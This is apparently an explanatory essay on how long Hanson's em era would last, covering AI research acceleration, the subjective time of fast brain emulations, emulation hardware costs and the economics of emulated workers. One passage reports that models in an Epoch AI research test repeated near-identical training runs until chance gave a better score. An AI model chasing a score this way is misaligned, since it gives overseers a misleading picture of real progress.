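Cotra also distinguishes making researchers faster from hiring more of them, which hurts Hanson's case. Cotra defines a tenfold gain in labour as each researcher getting ten days' work done in a day, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people, since a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work as one person. A fast em has this advantage of speed. If diminishing returns apply only to the number of researchers and not to their speed, a million ems at 1,000 times human speed would get through the commenter's 400 years in about two weeks instead of 1.3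 years. Two weeks is too optimistic, because their experiments would not also run a thousand times faster, but 1.3 years may well be too long.

Designed AI would also start to help with AI research before it reached human level. In Hanson's calculation, every doubling of the em economy brings the same amount of AI progress until that point. But today's models already do a good deal of AI research while falling short of human researchers in other ways, so the last stretch before human level might go much faster than the earlier ones.

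How much faster depends on a quantity that economists and forecasters call *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency doubles each time research inputs double, *r* is 1. Once AI does the research itself, more efficient algorithms allow the same computers to do more research. Progress then keeps accelerating on fixed hardware if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines one reason estimates of *r* may be too high. Some algorithms give large gains only in large training runs, so researchers measuring past progress have partly attributed the effects of growing computing power to the algorithms. Davidson thinks the error is probably small, but AI companies have not published the data needed to settle the question.

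Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

A test by the research group Epoch AI had less dramatic results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the group asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. The better one achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, and the other achieved no real gain. Both repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Newer models that already knew the human method also failed to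 match it fully, so models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

This suggests that the feedback loop for designed AI is still incomplete. It is much weaker evidence about ems, because an em of someone who helped invent the human method would have that person's judgement and skill from the first day. The commenter's project would use such ems, so the shortcomings of today's models would not slow it down.

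All these estimates treat progress as fairly smooth. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson describing the alternative, in which a single AI system and a small supporting team start with tiny resources and find one big innovation in AI software. Hanson considers this unlikely. He told AI Impacts that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that even a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works. He gave the example of locomotives, the best of which have improved fairly smoothly in speed and efficiency since about 1800. Neural networks fit this pattern only in part, because one general method advanced many fields together, though it took many small improvements to get there. If human-level AI depended on a single missing idea, nobody could calculate the length of the em era from growth rates, because ems might find the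 idea during the first doubling or still be searching after twenty.

### If little work remains

The premise that centuries of work remain matters more than any of these corrections, and Hanson's forecast has fared badly. One reader has since commented under *Researcher Returns Diminish* that the post "has aged badly".

Suppose instead that ten years of work on designed AI remain when ems become cheap. By Hanson's conversion, that is two-thirds of a doubling, or about 20 days in an economy that doubles monthly. If half of the growth comes from making more ems, the era lasts 40 days. The table gives a month and a half with square-root returns, and five and a half months if doubling the pace takes ten times the effort.

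Even these figures overstate the length of the em era, because they assume the em economy is already running at full speed. In the passage on growth trends, Hanson expects the transition to the faster economy to take roughly a decade. Ten years of remaining work would be finished by then, even if nobody used ems to speed it up.

The premise might still hold in some futures. The amount of work left would depend on why designed AI had stalled long enough for emulations to arrive first. If present methods hit a barrier that nobody knew how to get past, a great deal of work might remain, and Hanson's calculation could apply again with a new but unknown value of *T*. If governments had halted AI development just short of human level, little work would remain, and the em era would last about as long as the halt. Each doubling of the em economy would also make the halt harder to enforce, because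 more people could afford the hardware and emulated researchers to finish the work in secret.

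## How long a short era would be for fast minds

Hanson accepts that the em era may last only a year or two by the calendar, but he denies that this would make it short for the ems. An em on fast enough hardware would live through centuries in that time, and he thinks whole civilisations could come and go before designed AI took over. The conversion is

experienced years = clock years × speed

where speed is the number of times faster than a human brain the em runs.

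| Speed (human = 1) | A two-year era feels like | One month feels like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1 month |
| 5 | 10 years | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 2,000 years | 83 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2 million years | 83,000 years |

At 1,000 times human speed, a two-year era would last 2,000 subjective years, and no em would work through all of it. Most ems are short-lived copies, and Hanson told Klein that the others have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. The era would therefore span about twenty of these longer careers in succession.

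### Why Hanson expects a speed of about 1,000

Hanson's figure of 1,000 times human speed comes from an argument about careers. He expects minds to become less flexible as they adapt to particular work, until younger workers outcompete them. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said this would happen after roughly a subjective century. Ideally, a worker would finish that century before the economy had changed so much that early training was useless, and Hanson takes one economic doubling as the limit. Fitting 100 years into a one-month doubling requires a speed of 100 ÷ (1/12), or 1,200 times human speed, which is close to his round figure.

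If ems always choose their speed this way, the calendar drops out of the calculation. The speed is the length of a career divided by the doubling time, and the era lasts the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. Multiplying the two gives

experienced length = number of doublings × length of a career

If the economy doubles every month and ems run at 1,200 times human speed, they experience 1,000 years over ten doublings. They experience the same 1,000 years if it doubles every year and they run at 100 times human speed. This protects Hanson's argument from one common objection. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks will prevent the world economy from ever doubling even once a year. If Caplan is right, ems have less reason to run fast and the era lasts longer by the calendar, but it still contains as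 many careers.

Under the same formula, the estimate of experienced length is only as reliable as the count of doublings. If ten years of work on designed AI remained when cheap ems arrived, the era would last two-thirds of a doubling, or about 67 experienced years, which is too short for the first ems to finish a career.

A career could also span more than one doubling of the economy. Innovation changes jobs, but an economy that grows by making more ems can double without changing anyone's job much. If half of growth came from copying, as Hanson suggests it might, a career could span two doublings and 600 times human speed would be enough. Employers could also retrain one em and copy it, so it matters less whether every worker's training lasts a century.

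### What speed costs and what it leaves unchanged

Hanson expects the hardware an em needs to rise in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed, so the amount of hardware limits the total amount of experience. Computers that can run a million ems at human speed would produce 2 million years of experience in two years. The same computers could instead run 1,000 ems at 1,000 times human speed. Each would live through 2,000 years, and the total would still be 2 million. But more of the thinking could happen in sequence. That matters for a legal system or a scientific tradition, in which each generation builds on the one before.

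Grace (2015) points out in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. Faster ems therefore get slightly more experience for their money, and slowing an em down saves little once memory is the main cost.

Physical processes don't speed up. To an em at 1,000 times human speed, an hour's drive would feel like six weeks, and a factory that takes one to three months to make its own mass in machinery would seem to take 83 to 250 years. Hanson expects this to make production very local and to discourage space travel. He calculates that such ems could meet comfortably in virtual reality only within 15 kilometres of each other. Light makes that round trip in a tenth of a millisecond, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second. A reply from across the Atlantic would seem to take about a minute.

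The em economy would therefore seem slow to its own workers. It would double once in 83 subjective years, growing about 0.8 per cent a year, whereas today's economy doubles every fifteen years. Ems would have subjective centuries to write laws, develop software and found religions, but their material surroundings would change less in a subjective decade than ours do in a decade.

Biological humans would experience only the two years. Some retired ems would experience much less, because they would slow down to save money. Grace reports Hanson's estimates that the slowest would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. At the middle estimate, a two-year era would last about six thousandths of a second for them.

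The fast ems' long history is mostly a danger to these slower minds. Caplan argued on Econlib that a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation adds up to a very high risk in each human generation. Suppose an em generation lasts 30 experienced years, which is 11 days at 1,000 times human speed, and carries a 0.1 per cent chance of war with humans. A two-year era would have about 67 generations and a total risk of roughly 6 per cent. Over 30 calendar years, the risk would be 63 per cent. Caplan also expected the risk per generation to rise as ems developed a separate identity.

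Designed AI would be fast too. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo in about a minute. A person might need several hours, and an em at five times human speed would need most of an hour. Ems running at about 1,000 times human speed who had a month's warning of designed AI would experience 83 years in which to prepare, but anyone improving the AI could use equally fast researchers in that month.

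### How fast emulations could run

Hanson's speeds assume that an em runs faster when it gets more processors. With current connections between chips, adding processors would probably stop increasing an em's speed at about five times human speed. Brain simulations advance in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time. In each step, all the chips update their neurons and exchange signals, and none can start the next step until the others have finished. They have 100 microseconds to do this at human speed, and 20 at five times human speed.

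Suppose an emulation needs 20,000 chips to hold its synapses in memory. Each chip then holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes around 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for communication. At ten times human speed, each step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the update.

At that limit, an emulation would experience a two-year era as ten years, a tenth of one career. The effect on skills may be worse than the effect on history. Five years of professional training would take a calendar year, and an economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger by graduation. Unless most of that growth came from copying, the profession might have changed beyond recognition.

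Adding chips would leave each one with fewer neurons to update, but more signals would have to travel between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that these connections can be the bottleneck even when there is enough memory. Experiments on small circuits have already run into this problem. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the 77,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex. It ran at 22.7 times natural speed on four chips, a record for that circuit, but at most 15.6 times on eight. Updating the simple neurons in this model takes little time, so a more detailed model might gain more from extra chips. But the circuit has only about a millionth of the neurons in a human brain, and the whole-brain simulation at Fudan University ran at 1/120 of natural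 speed.

Better software can reduce the traffic. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulating 100 trillion synapses, describes how earlier groups divided their models among chips and routed signals in two stages so that fewer signals had to travel far. The paper itself is more about size than speed.

Future hardware could raise the limit a good deal. In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) compared attempts published between 2018 and 2023 to speed up simulations of the same square millimetre of cortex. Researchers are aiming for 100 times natural speed. Each simulation step would then last one microsecond, and delivering a message over a modern network takes about half of that. Extrapolating from past progress, Senk, Kurth and colleagues doubted that ordinary processors would reach even ten times natural speed without much better algorithms, but found 100 times plausible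 for specialised hardware. Schöfmann's team has since passed twenty times with commercial AI chips that keep memory next to each processor core, so the estimate for ordinary processors may have been too pessimistic.

More radical designs are faster still. BrainScaleS, an analogue system, gives each neuron its own electronic circuit and runs 10,000 times faster than biology, but so far it can fit only a scaled-down version of the cortical circuit. Digital chips modelled on the brain do less work when fewer neurons fire, which can save time. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports that a model of the fruit fly brain ran faster than real time on such chips, but only at lower levels of activity. Most of these tests leave out learning, and Senk and colleagues expect long-term changes in synapses to make simulations slower.

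The speed of light does not rule out Hanson's figure. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and light in an optical cable travels about 2 million times faster. A computer 300 metres across is about 2,000 times wider than a brain, so signal delays would limit it to running an em at about 1,000 times human speed. A smaller machine would have a higher limit. These limits leave no time for the computing itself, so in practice an em at 1,000 times human speed would need a much more compact machine than a present-day data centre.

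Human emulations are unlikely before the late 2040s, so engineers have time to build one. But nobody has yet simulated the full square millimetre of cortex at 100 times natural speed, and even at that speed an emulation would fit only two careers into two years.

### Calendar time, doublings and experienced time

The three ways of measuring the era can make the same events look very different. The first three cases below assume ten doublings, as in Hanson's basic calculation, and the last assumes that only ten years of work on designed AI remain.

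| Case | Calendar time | Doublings | Experienced time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly doubling, ems at 1,000 times human speed | 10 months | 10 | 830 years |
| Monthly doubling, ems at 5 times human speed | 10 months | 10 | 4 years |
| Yearly doubling, ems at 100 times human speed | 10 years | 10 | 1,000 years |
| Monthly doubling, ems at 1,000 times human speed, little AI work left | 20 days | 0.7 | 55 years |

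Doublings measure how much the economy grows while ems do its work, but how much can happen among the ems themselves depends on the time they experience. In 830 years, they could develop new institutions and lose them, and many working lives could follow one another. Hanson was answering readers who thought the era too short to be worth studying, and he is right if ems are as fast as he expects. At five times human speed, his answer fails because ems would experience only four years, which is hardly enough for a change of government.

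Fast ems could experience a long era of employment that was short by the calendar. If they ran a million times faster than humans, a single day would last about 2,700 years for them. Making ems faster would lengthen the era they experience, but it wouldn't delay designed AI and could bring it sooner if some of them worked on it. Hardware owners would also pay for power and cooling by calendar time, so they would have the same reason to switch to a cheaper designed system however long the ems felt they had been working.

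## What it costs to run an emulation and an AI

How readily hardware owners would switch to designed AI depends on how much hardware each kind of mind needs. One author roughly estimates that an em running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the chips that AI companies use, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, while a leading language model runs on about 8 to 16 of the same chips. Nobody can test the em figure until there is an em to run, but most of the steps behind it are simple arithmetic, so it is fairly easy to see which assumptions matter.

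### From synapses to chips

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses. The estimate starts from the more detailed of two reference models in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Each neuron consists of five connected electrical compartments, and each synapse becomes temporarily stronger or weaker with repeated use. The computer advances the model 10,000 times for every second of brain time, and each synapse takes about 8 arithmetic operations per step:

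170 trillion synapses × 10,000 steps × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The neurons themselves add only about 2 per cent.

Hardware on this scale is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 is fastest at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which language models do constantly. Brain simulations have little use for this, because each neuron connects to only a few thousand others. On the circuits that a brain simulation can use, an H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the brain model needs about 209,000 chips. Moving the data requires even more chips. Reading 16 bytes for every synapse at every step means moving 27 billion gigabytes a second, which would take 400,000 to a million chips even with well-organised software.

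Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second, so a given synapse receives no signal in more than 99.9 per cent of steps. Between signals, its state decays along a known curve. The computer can therefore skip the synapse until a signal arrives and then calculate all the decay at once, in about 100 operations. At one signal a second, this takes 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

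The simulation as a whole gains less than this 800-fold saving, perhaps 10 to 50 times, because the neurons still need an update at every step and each signal has to reach synapses scattered across thousands of chips. The reference model also leaves out long-term learning, which an employer would need and which roughly doubles the computation. Storing numbers less precisely makes up for that by doubling the chips' speed. The total is between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, which about 5,000 chips could handle in the middle case.

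Memory is then the limit, because the computer has to store every synapse, even the idle ones. With learning included, each synapse takes about 20 bytes, or 3.5 petabytes for the brain (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the synapses takes about 40,000 chips. The lower figures assume that an em can manage without its weakest synapses. Deleting enough of them to reduce storage to about 2 petabytes would lower the requirement to roughly 20,000 chips, and reducing it to 1 petabyte would lower it to roughly 10,000. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such cuts, and an em that has to learn might need some of those synapses later. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the middle case of 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour.

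### How the estimate compares with existing simulations

The largest brain simulation so far, described in *CerebroSim*, has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that leads the TOP500 ranking for data-intensive work. The model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. At 576 gigabytes each, those nodes hold about 2.7 petabytes, or 27 bytes per synapse. That is close to the 20 bytes assumed above, even though the simulated synapses never change.

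The simulation used only about 1 per cent of the nodes' peak computing speed, as we would expect if arithmetic was not the bottleneck. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) likewise identifies the bottleneck as memory size and the speed of moving data.

One technique in *CerebroSim* cut memory use to 22 per cent in a smaller test, but it would not work for an em. The software stores no synapses and instead regenerates a neuron's connections from a random seed each time the neuron fires. This works because the model's wiring is random, within statistical limits taken from brain scans, and never changes. An em's synapses would hold one person's memories and professional training, so the computer would have to store them.

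*CerebroSim* gives no speed relative to a living brain. The largest simulation with a published speed is still Fudan University's, which had 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran at about 1/120 of natural speed when its neurons fired about 30 times a second, and at 1/65 when they fired about 7 times a second (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*).

Even at the faster rate, an hour of brain time on the Fudan model's 14,012 chips would use about 900,000 chip-hours, 45 times the middle estimate for an em. Better chips would account for part of that difference, since the Fudan chips had only 16 gigabytes of memory each. But the Fudan model was also much simpler, with no learning, no signal delays, and time steps ten times longer. The estimate of $40,000 an hour therefore depends on a big improvement over anything researchers have demonstrated.

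If ems need more biological detail than the reference model has, they could require far more computing power. The Allen Institute and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex of 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, treating each neuron as a branching tree of many compartments. According to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the simulation ran about 32 times slower than a living mouse brain. A human brain has some 6,500 times as many synapses. If the computation grew in proportion, simulating one in that much detail in real time would take about 200,000 machines like Fugaku.

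### Comparing an emulation with a person and with an AI

Suppose a senior professional costs an employer $200 an hour. An em of that person, at $40,000 an hour, would cost 200 times as much. If the same chips could run it at five times human speed, roughly the most that present connections between chips allow, an hour of its work would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much. The comparison is reasonably fair because the employer gets the same kind of work from the same kind of mind. It leaves out the cost of scanning the brain and some advantages of software, such as starting every task with a rested copy.

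The 20,000 chips that run one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The number of copies matters only if the AI can do the job. If it can, the figure probably understates its advantage, because one copy of a model usually serves several users at once and writes much faster than a person. Future models may be larger. If each copy needed 100 chips, the same hardware would run only 200 copies, though presumably more capable ones.

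Comparing the cost of a finished product gives the largest gap between ems and AI, but it is also the least fair comparison. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo costs between 3 and 9 cents. An em that spent three hours on it at human speed would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. But the em's three hours include reading, thinking and discarding drafts, while the AI's few cents cover only the final text. If the AI used a hundred times as many tokens to research and reason first, its memo would cost $3 to $9, and the em's would still cost more than ten thousand times as much.

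An employer would want to know the cost of a finished job at an acceptable standard. Nobody can measure that for an em, so these ratios are only a rough guide. But an em would be only as good at the job as the person it was copied from, and it would have to be extraordinarily good to make up for costing a thousand times more to run.

### How much cheaper an emulation could be

The brain may do far less useful computation than a detailed simulation of it requires. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the computation needed to match the brain's performance at tasks. One adds up the computation required to reproduce learning and the signalling between neurons, and gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. In a summary of the report for its funder, Open Philanthropy,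 Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. That is 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs before any savings, and at least 300 times less than it needs after them. About 15 H100s could supply this much computation on their slower circuits, for $30 an hour.

This argument supports cheap designed AI at least as well as it supports cheap emulations. Carlsmith's figure is for software that can do what a brain does by any method, not necessarily by copying a particular brain. If that software suits the H100's fast multiplying circuits, as language models do, one chip at $2 an hour could supply 10¹⁵ operations a second.

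An em, on the other hand, has to store a particular person's brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which uses the brain as a unit for measuring a civilisation's computing power, puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes (one petabyte). Storing that much would fill the memory of 12,500 H100s and cost $25,000 an hour, even if the computation were free. An em could get near Carlsmith's figure only if somebody compressed it into a much smaller network, and it is uncertain how much of the person would survive.

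Simpler neuron models are also limited by memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simplest common model takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, while detailed ones take hundreds or more than a thousand. With simple neurons and synapses that update only when a signal arrives, emulating the whole brain would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Around 150 chips could do that much arithmetic, but their memory could hold less than 1 per cent of the synapses.

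A more promising way to save money is to buy memory without buying so many processors. In the middle estimate, an em needs 20,000 chips for their memory but only about 5,000 for their arithmetic, so three-quarters of the computing power is wasted. Each of LineShine's nodes has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory plus a smaller amount of fast memory, and about 4,000 nodes could hold 2 petabytes. A machine designed this way might cut the cost of an em to a quarter. But ordinary memory is slower, and nobody has shown that it is fast enough to run a detailed, learning brain at human speed.

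The record-breaking simulation by Schöfmann and colleagues used four special-purpose chips that together held only 300 million synapses, so emulating a human brain would take more than two million such chips. They use about 13 nanojoules each time a signal reaches a synapse, while the best graphics chip in the same comparison used 74. If a brain's 170 trillion synapses each received one signal a second, the special-purpose chips would draw 2.2 megawatts. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $220 an hour, slightly more than the professional, and this is for simple neurons that do not learn. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that much more efficient hardware is physically possible, but it would have to be very different from today's.

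### What falling prices would and wouldn't change

Hardware gets cheaper, and ems are not expected for decades. Cutting the cost of an em from $40,000 an hour to the professional's $200 would take between seven and eight halvings, or one fewer if the cost started at $20,000 and one more if it started at $80,000. If the price of a chip-hour halved every two years, an em would cost no more than the professional in about 15 years, which is before even Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation. If it halved every four years, this would take about 30 years. The price of memory matters most, and it could fall more slowly than the price of computation.

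Hanson's scenario needs larger reductions than this, because he expects ems to become far cheaper than human workers in general. The cost of running an em would have to halve about twelve times to match a worker who earns $10 an hour. His scenario also needs a great deal of hardware. By one forecast, the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 ems if the chips did nothing else. Running an em for each of the world's 3.5 billion workers would take the equivalent of 70 trillion H100s. However, Hanson's em era starts only when ems are affordable. If scanning and brain modelling take until the end of the century, computers may well be cheap enough by then.

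Cheaper chips reduce the cost of running emulations and designed AI by the same proportion. The table shows costs per hour, assuming that an emulation needs 20,000 chips and a copy of an AI model needs 8 to 16.

| | At $2 per chip-hour | After eight halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Senior professional | $200 | $200 |
| Em at human speed | $40,000 | $156 |
| One copy of an AI model | $16 to $32 | 6 to 13 cents |
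| Em's cost as a multiple of the AI's | 1,250 to 2,500 | 1,250 to 2,500 |

After the chip price halves eight times, the em costs less than the professional but still more than a thousand times as much as the AI. The chip price cancels out of that ratio, so the ratio changes only if one of them needs more or less hardware. It would fall if developers used cheaper chips to run larger models, but they would do that only to get better work. They can also train smaller models to do the same work, whereas the size of an em depends on the size of a brain. To fit on 16 H100s, an em would have to use only about one bit of memory for every 17 synapses.

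Machines with a lot of memory could narrow the cost gap by helping emulations more than AI, but after a fourfold saving, an emulation would still cost hundreds of times as much to run as an AI.

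## Why comparative advantage may not protect emulated workers

A worker who is worse than a rival at every task can still have a paid job. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in whatever they are least bad at and trading for the rest. Some economists think it could keep biological humans in work even after AI surpasses them at every task. It protects an emulation (em) much less, because an em can't work without hardware that could be running AI.

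### A worker who is worse at everything

Suppose the economy has only two jobs, drafting contracts and answering letters. A machine running designed AI can draft 10 contracts or answer 100 letters in an hour, and it rents for $20 an hour. If AI does both jobs, competition pushes prices down to $2 for a contract and 20 cents for a letter, so the machine earns $20 an hour at either job.

A biological clerk can draft one contract or answer 50 letters in an hour. The AI is ten times as fast at contracts but only twice as fast at letters. If she spends the hour on letters, she frees half an hour of machine time, in which the AI can draft five contracts. She gives up only the one contract she could have drafted. Her work is worth $10 an hour, and nobody gains by dismissing her, because her brain can't run the AI.

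Now suppose somebody emulates the clerk, and the em works at her speed and needs only one machine. This is a generous assumption, because an em would probably need over a thousand times as much hardware as a copy of a leading AI model.

| | Contracts an hour | Letters an hour | Best earnings | Hardware rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on one machine | 10 | 100 | $20 | $20 |
| Biological clerk | 1 | 50 | $10 | none |
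| Em of the clerk on one machine | 1 | 50 | $10 | $20 |

The em has the clerk's skills, so it is also relatively better at letters, but it loses $10 an hour. The machine's owner could run the AI and get 100 letters instead of 50. Unlike the clerk, who adds an hour of labor, the em uses a machine-hour that could have gone to the AI.

David Ricardo's original example of comparative advantage, from 1817, assumed that capital and labour stayed in their own countries. Portugal could make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, yet England still benefited from making cloth and trading it for wine. Ricardo wrote that if capital and labour could move freely, it would be better to make both goods in Portugal. Hardware running an emulation can be switched to an AI as quickly as a different program can be loaded, so comparative advantage may not protect emulated workers as it protected English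 cloth-making.

### What an emulation has to beat

The same comparison works for any number of tasks. For task *i*, let *e*ᵢ be the amount that an em completes per hour on one unit of hardware, *a*ᵢ the amount that AI completes, and *p*ᵢ the price of the work. If AI developers charge no fee, owners can get a rent *r* equal to the highest value of *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ across all tasks. An em is worth running only if, for at least one task,

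*p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ ≥ *r*

Since *r* is at least *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ for every task, this can be true only if *e*ᵢ is at least *a*ᵢ. An em therefore needs an absolute advantage per unit of hardware in some task, whereas a biological worker needs only a comparative advantage.

A small advantage over AI could let ems take over a whole trade. If an em answered 120 letters an hour at 20 cents each, it would earn $24 an hour on a machine that rents for $20, and investors would make more copies. The price of a letter would fall to about 17 cents, at which point an em would just cover its rent and AI would not. Ems would then answer all the letters, but for no more than subsistence pay. Even if ems were the best in the world at a task, they would still need enough buyers willing to pay $20 for an hour of it.

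With realistic hardware needs, an em would have to produce at least a thousand times as much value per hour as a copy of an AI model, which it has no chance of doing in a job the AI does well. But if the AI can't do the job at all, *a*ᵢ is zero and the em only has to find buyers who will cover its rent.

Hanson accepts in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* that the outcome depends on which kind of software is more productive at which tasks. He denies that ems would obviously lose, partly because existing institutions suit human minds.

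Human wages are weak evidence that ems could compete with designed AI. Hanson told Gizmodo that employers still pay far more to rent human workers than to rent machines, which he took as a sign of how much value humans create. But people earn a lot partly because nobody can copy a good worker, and wages don't measure output per unit of hardware. A clerk can therefore be worth hiring at $10 an hour even if running her em would lose money.

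Any advantage might also be brief. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that fall comes from better chips, which would help ems too. If most of it comes from better models, an em with a tenfold cost advantage over AI would lose it in about a year.

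### Which results about human wages carry over

Economists who study how advanced AI would affect human wages usually assume that workers need no computing power. Their conclusions can be very different for workers who do need it, such as brain emulations.

In an early growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson counts total labour as human labour plus the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it, whether uploads or AI. Investors choose between these machine workers and ordinary computers, so both must earn the same return. A computer's yearly earnings must cover interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. At 10 per cent interest, with prices halving every two years, a $30,000 computer must earn about $13,400 a year before electricity costs.

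In Hanson's model, wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices. This can be disastrous for people whose food doesn't get cheaper, but not for an em, because its rent falls at the same rate. However, the model treats ems and AI as interchangeable. If an em instead did half as much work as an AI on the same computer, it would earn only half the return investors require, and they would buy no ems.

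In the much-debated *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that comparative advantage could preserve well-paid human work. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The human should see the patient because the computing power produces more in engineering. But if an em of that doctor ran on the same unit, it would produce only $200 an hour on hardware that could produce $2,000.

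Smith adds that as AI makes the world richer, the opportunity cost of using it for anything but its best use keeps rising. This helps human doctors, but it raises the rent ems must pay for computing power. Chip rents already show some sign of this. On his podcast in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel said that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though better chips had arrived, because smarter models had made computing power more valuable. If rents keep rising like this, ems will take longer to become affordable than a steady fall in chip prices would suggest.

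When Smith reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he stressed that comparative advantage protects humans only if some limit applies to AI and not to them. Computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because humans need them too. Horses lost their place in cities partly because the land under their stables became more valuable for other uses. Ems need computing power as well as energy and land, so they would compete with AI for all three.

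*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) gives a formula for wages in an economy where AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. Let α be the computing power that AI needs to do a worker's job, and *A* the price of a unit of computing power. If AI does some of that work too, the wage tends towards *A*α, because that is what hiring the worker saves. For example, if a clerk saves half a machine-hour and a machine-hour costs $20, she earns $10. An emulated worker would also earn *A*α, but it would have to pay *Ah* to run, where *h* is the computing power it uses. It breaks even only if α is at least *h*, no matter how rich the economy is or how cheap chips become.

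Restrepo also explains why AI wouldn't simply leave humans the tasks they are relatively best at. If AI did only some of the work that growth depends on, output from the rest would stay fixed and hold back growth, so computing power spreads to all essential work. Humans may keep some inessential jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, where workers are so plentiful and cheap that automating the work would waste computing power. Ems couldn't rely on these jobs, because work that doesn't justify the computing power for an AI can't justify the larger amount an em would need.

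Restrepo's most encouraging result is that workers as a group earn at least as much after advanced AI as before it. Any representative group of them could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as they did before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to stay. Restrepo points out that the proof fails if the workers need a scarce input that the AI economy also uses. Ems need chips, which they would have to rent from the AI economy even if they moved to a separate zone.

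Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model work as small tasks of differing complexity, with machines taking over increasingly complex ones. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, machines eventually take over all of them and wages collapse. In the paper's simulations, this takes 20 years in one case and five in another. If enough very complex tasks always remain, wages can rise forever.

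That long supply of difficult tasks is the most hopeful result for ems. It would give them jobs that AI couldn't do, but not high wages. Investors could copy an em that was good at those tasks until its pay only just covered the cost of its hardware, and the wages of humans in the same jobs would fall too. In Korinek and Suh's terms, cheap ems would themselves complete the automation of human work.

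Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage shows only that people gain from trade, not that their wages will buy enough food. In the long run, AI could bid up the price of land until many people couldn't earn enough to eat. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Ems could reach that point far sooner, because they need computing power instead of food, and AI companies are already buying as much of it as they can get.

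Simple examples of comparative advantage also leave out the practical difficulties of trade. Patel suggested that companies organised around AI might not want human workers even where comparative advantage favoured hiring them, because the AIs would think thousands of times faster and communicate in forms that people can't read. An em on fast hardware could narrow the speed gap, but it would still need the AIs' messages translated.

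### Eviction

Even without designed AI, ems would lose their hardware to more productive ems. Carl Shulman explained why in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", a 2008 post included in the book of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate on the future of AI. Once competition has brought ems close to subsistence, a slightly more productive em can offer more for hardware than the others can afford. If most ems earn $20 an hour and spend all of it on rent, copies of a newcomer who earns $21 can offer $20.50. Since investors can copy the newcomer without limit, a 5 per cent advantage is enough for its copies to displace all the others.

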